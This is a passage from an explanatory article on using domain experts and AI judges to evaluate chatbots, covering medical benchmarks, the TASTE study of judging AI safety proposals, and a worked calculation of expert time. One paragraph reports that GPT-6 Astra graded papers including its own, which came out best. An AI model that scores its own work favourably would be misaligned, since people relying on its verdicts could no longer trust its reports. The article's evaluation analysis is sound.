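| GPT-4, dietetics | Same choice | 64%, or 68% when told to act as an expert | Higher |
| GPT-4, mental health | Same choice | 60%, or 64% when told to act as an expert | Higher |
| GPT-4.1, HealthBench | Agreement, range | 55% to 75% | 55% to 75% |
| GPT-5.1, ClinConsensus | Macro F1 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, ClinConsensus | Macro F1 | 0.777 | 0.772 |
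| Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' verdicts, ClinConsensus | Macro F1 | 0.826 | 0.772 |

The improvement from telling GPT-4 to act as an expert probably comes from a single question in each field, since one question in 25 is 4%. GPT-4 is also several generations old. The two medical tests are better evidence about current practice, and in both, the judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. But when two doctors often disagree, a judge can match their rate of agreement and still make mistakes that neither doctor would.

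GPT-5.1 was also much stricter than the doctors. It marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A hospital that required a chatbot to meet half its criteria might reject one that its own doctors would accept. The choice of judge had less effect on which models ranked highest. Four of the top five were the same whether the judge was GPT-5.1 or the trained Qwen3-8B. An AI judge may therefore be more useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot than for deciding whether either is good enough.

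The trained Qwen3-8B agreed with each group of physicians more than the groups agreed with each other. This could be because a model trained on many doctors' verdicts can learn what they have in common without copying each doctor's lapses. The researchers kept 11 models' answers out of the training data but do not describe keeping the cases separate, so Qwen3-8B may have learned how physicians applied the same criteria to other models' answers. It might do worse on new criteria, which most practitioners would need it to handle. The training also used more than 52,000 labelled decisions, far more than a small project could collect.

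### What it costs to set the standard

Writing the standard also took a lot of expert time. Each case in ClinConsensus took one physician 8 to 16 hours to write, depending on its difficulty, and another physician 2 to 4 hours to review. For all 2,500 cases, this comes to roughly 35,000 to 40,000 hours. The writing time works out at 16 to 32 minutes per criterion, though it also covered the case itself and a model answer. The five minutes per criterion assumed in the earlier HealthBench budget therefore looks low.

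A project can save doctors' time by not asking them to write every criterion. In ClinConsensus, criteria on matters such as clear communication and disclaimers recurred across many cases. Models met 60.2% of a set of these general criteria, but only 38.8% of those about the medical content of a particular case. A practitioner or a language model can probably draft the general criteria, so that doctors can spend their time on those about the drug, dose or test a particular patient needs.

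The practitioner also has to keep some expert time for checking the judge. If the lawyer and the judge agree on 75% of 50 verdicts, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 87%. With 200 verdicts, the range narrows to between 69% and 81%, but at five minutes each, the lawyer would need nearly 17 hours. A small team may have to accept the wider range and concentrate on criteria where a wrong verdict would be dangerous. It should repeat the check when it changes the judge or the wording of the criteria, which experts often revise as they read more answers.

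### Judging research proposals

A criterion such as "mentions the deadline" is fairly easy to apply, but much expert judgement is harder to break into such criteria. One example is judging whether a research idea is worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models could make that judgement about research on AI safety, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. The experts were AI researchers, so the developers did not have to translate another profession's language.

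Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them. Four of them read the proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs to discuss disagreements. The test consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most other models did about as well as guessing.

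With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way. Even so, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability evidently doesn't guarantee that a model shares these researchers' preferences.

Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although the instructions given to both models and researchers discouraged this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more time to reason. A practitioner who uses an AI judge can at least run each comparison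 in both orders and check whether the verdict changes.

The researchers' opinions weren't very stable either. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered view. The commenter made a similar complaint about the models, which wrote little before answering and could not search the web.

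Asking the researchers how confident they were helped identify the preferences that other researchers were more likely to share. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, hardly better than chance, and afterwards the figure was 49%. Among preferences held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68%, though only about a fifth of the comparisons met that standard. By the schedule in the paper, the ten researchers spent about 90 hours in all, or nearly an hour for each pair in the finished test. Recording confidence takes a few seconds, so a practitioner could do it with any expert, then check whether the confident verdicts are more reliable.

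A test at Carnegie Mellon University found a similar division with a newer judge. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-6 Astra assessed 135 papers that AI systems had written about open scientific problems. Scientists always agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research, but agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine systems that wrote the papers, and its own papers came out best. That result may have been fair, but people need to check a judge more closely when it grades its own work.

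### Editing the model's answers

An expert can correct a model's answer instead of judging it. This is usually quicker than writing one from scratch, and it gives the developer both an improved answer and a comparison to train on. But the draft may limit what the expert thinks about. A lawyer who is softening the tone of a reply may not notice that the model never asked which state the tenant lives in.

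When OpenAI built HealthBench, it tested whether physicians could improve its models' answers by editing them. Answers that physicians wrote without help scored lowest, but physicians' edits raised the scores of answers from September 2024 models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. When OpenAI repeated the test with its April 2025 models, the edits no longer raised the scores.

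The result measures scores on a rubric, and doctors don't normally write long replies to patients in a chat window. A physician who cuts a confusing paragraph may help the patient but lose points for omitting the facts it contained. Still, later tests gave similar results, including HealthBench Professional, where physicians with unlimited time scored below the models.

In ClinConsensus, physicians' own answers met about 10 of the 30 criteria for each case (34%). Other physicians marked them, so a strict AI judge can't explain the low score. When physicians marked the 11 models' answers, those met about 16 of 30. The two sets of cases were different, and most of the physicians who wrote and marked the doctors' answers were still in training. Even so, these figures give little support for having a typical doctor rewrite a typical model's answer.

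A doctor whose answer scores lower than a model's can still know something the model missed. Suppose the model's answer meets 16 of 30 criteria and the doctor's meets 10. If the doctor's 10 were spread evenly across the 30, nearly five would be among the 14 that the model missed. The real number is probably smaller, since both are likely to cover the obvious points. Asking the doctor only what is missing or dangerous can add these points to the model's answer, while asking for a rewrite may lose some of the 16 it already met.

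Experts are most useful where models make the same mistakes. In 160 of the ClinConsensus cases, all 11 models met fewer than 10 criteria. One of these cases involved a cancer patient whose immunotherapy might have inflamed the lungs, and every model left out the same specialist tests and steps for managing the drug's side effects. A second model asked to review one of these answers might well have found nothing wrong with it. A lung specialist would have been much more likely to notice the omission, and could turn it into a criterion for an AI judge to check from then on.

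If a model is usually better than the expert correcting it, some of the corrections will make it worse. A practitioner could guard against this by showing other experts the original and edited answers, without saying which is which, and training only on the edits they prefer. That takes more expert time, so it makes sense to start with a small sample. If the reviewers prefer the original half the time, the experts should probably stop editing and look for serious omissions instead.

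### Spending the next hour

A practitioner who has one more hour with the lawyer can compare the options by their expected improvement per expert minute:

chance that the feedback works × improvement if it works ÷ minutes of expert time

Suppose a practitioner can use an expert's time either to label more chatbot replies or to write a new criterion. The labels would train the program that flags dangerous replies, so that a person can check them before a tenant sees them. The criterion would require any reply about court papers to tell the tenant to find out the deadline for responding. An AI judge would apply it during the chatbot's next round of training. The practitioner measures improvement by the number of dangerous replies avoided per 1,000 conversations about eviction. All the figures in this example are invented.

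In an hour, the lawyer can label 12 replies at five minutes each. To estimate how much these labels would help, the practitioner retrains the flagging program without the most recent 120 labels and finds that it misses 120 dangerous replies per 1,000 instead of 100. Those 120 labels helped the program catch 20 more dangerous replies per 1,000, so another 12 might help it catch two more. This estimate already allows for the chance that some labels make no difference.

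The lawyer would spend 30 minutes writing the criterion and the other 30 checking the judge's verdicts on six replies. About 40 replies per 1,000 are dangerous because they omit the deadline. The practitioner thinks training would fix half of these if the judge applied the criterion properly, and puts the chance of the judge doing so at 40%.

| | More labels | New criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
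| Expected reduction in dangerous replies per 1,000 | 120 fewer labels let through 20 more, so 12 × 20 ÷ 120 = 2 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 40 = 8 |
| Reduction per expert minute | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The lawyer should write the criterion. The estimates are crude, but the criterion would still be the better choice if the labels were worth three times as much as the practitioner thinks. It would not be if the missing deadline affected fewer than 10 replies per 1,000, or if training on the criterion caused enough new faults. For example, a chatbot that warned every tenant about court papers might frighten someone who only wanted a tap repaired.

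The answer can change an hour later. If the next most common fault affects only 8 replies per 1,000, a criterion for it would prevent an expected 1.6 dangerous replies on the same assumptions. Twelve more labels would then be slightly better, provided they would still prevent about two. If the rarer fault could lead to a tenant losing their home while most of the others only waste an afternoon, the practitioner should count it more heavily, and the lawyer can help decide how much more.

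The calculation can compare only faults that somebody has already noticed. To find others, the lawyer should spend a few minutes of each hour reading randomly chosen replies and answering an open question about what is wrong with them, even though nobody can estimate beforehand what the lawyer will find.
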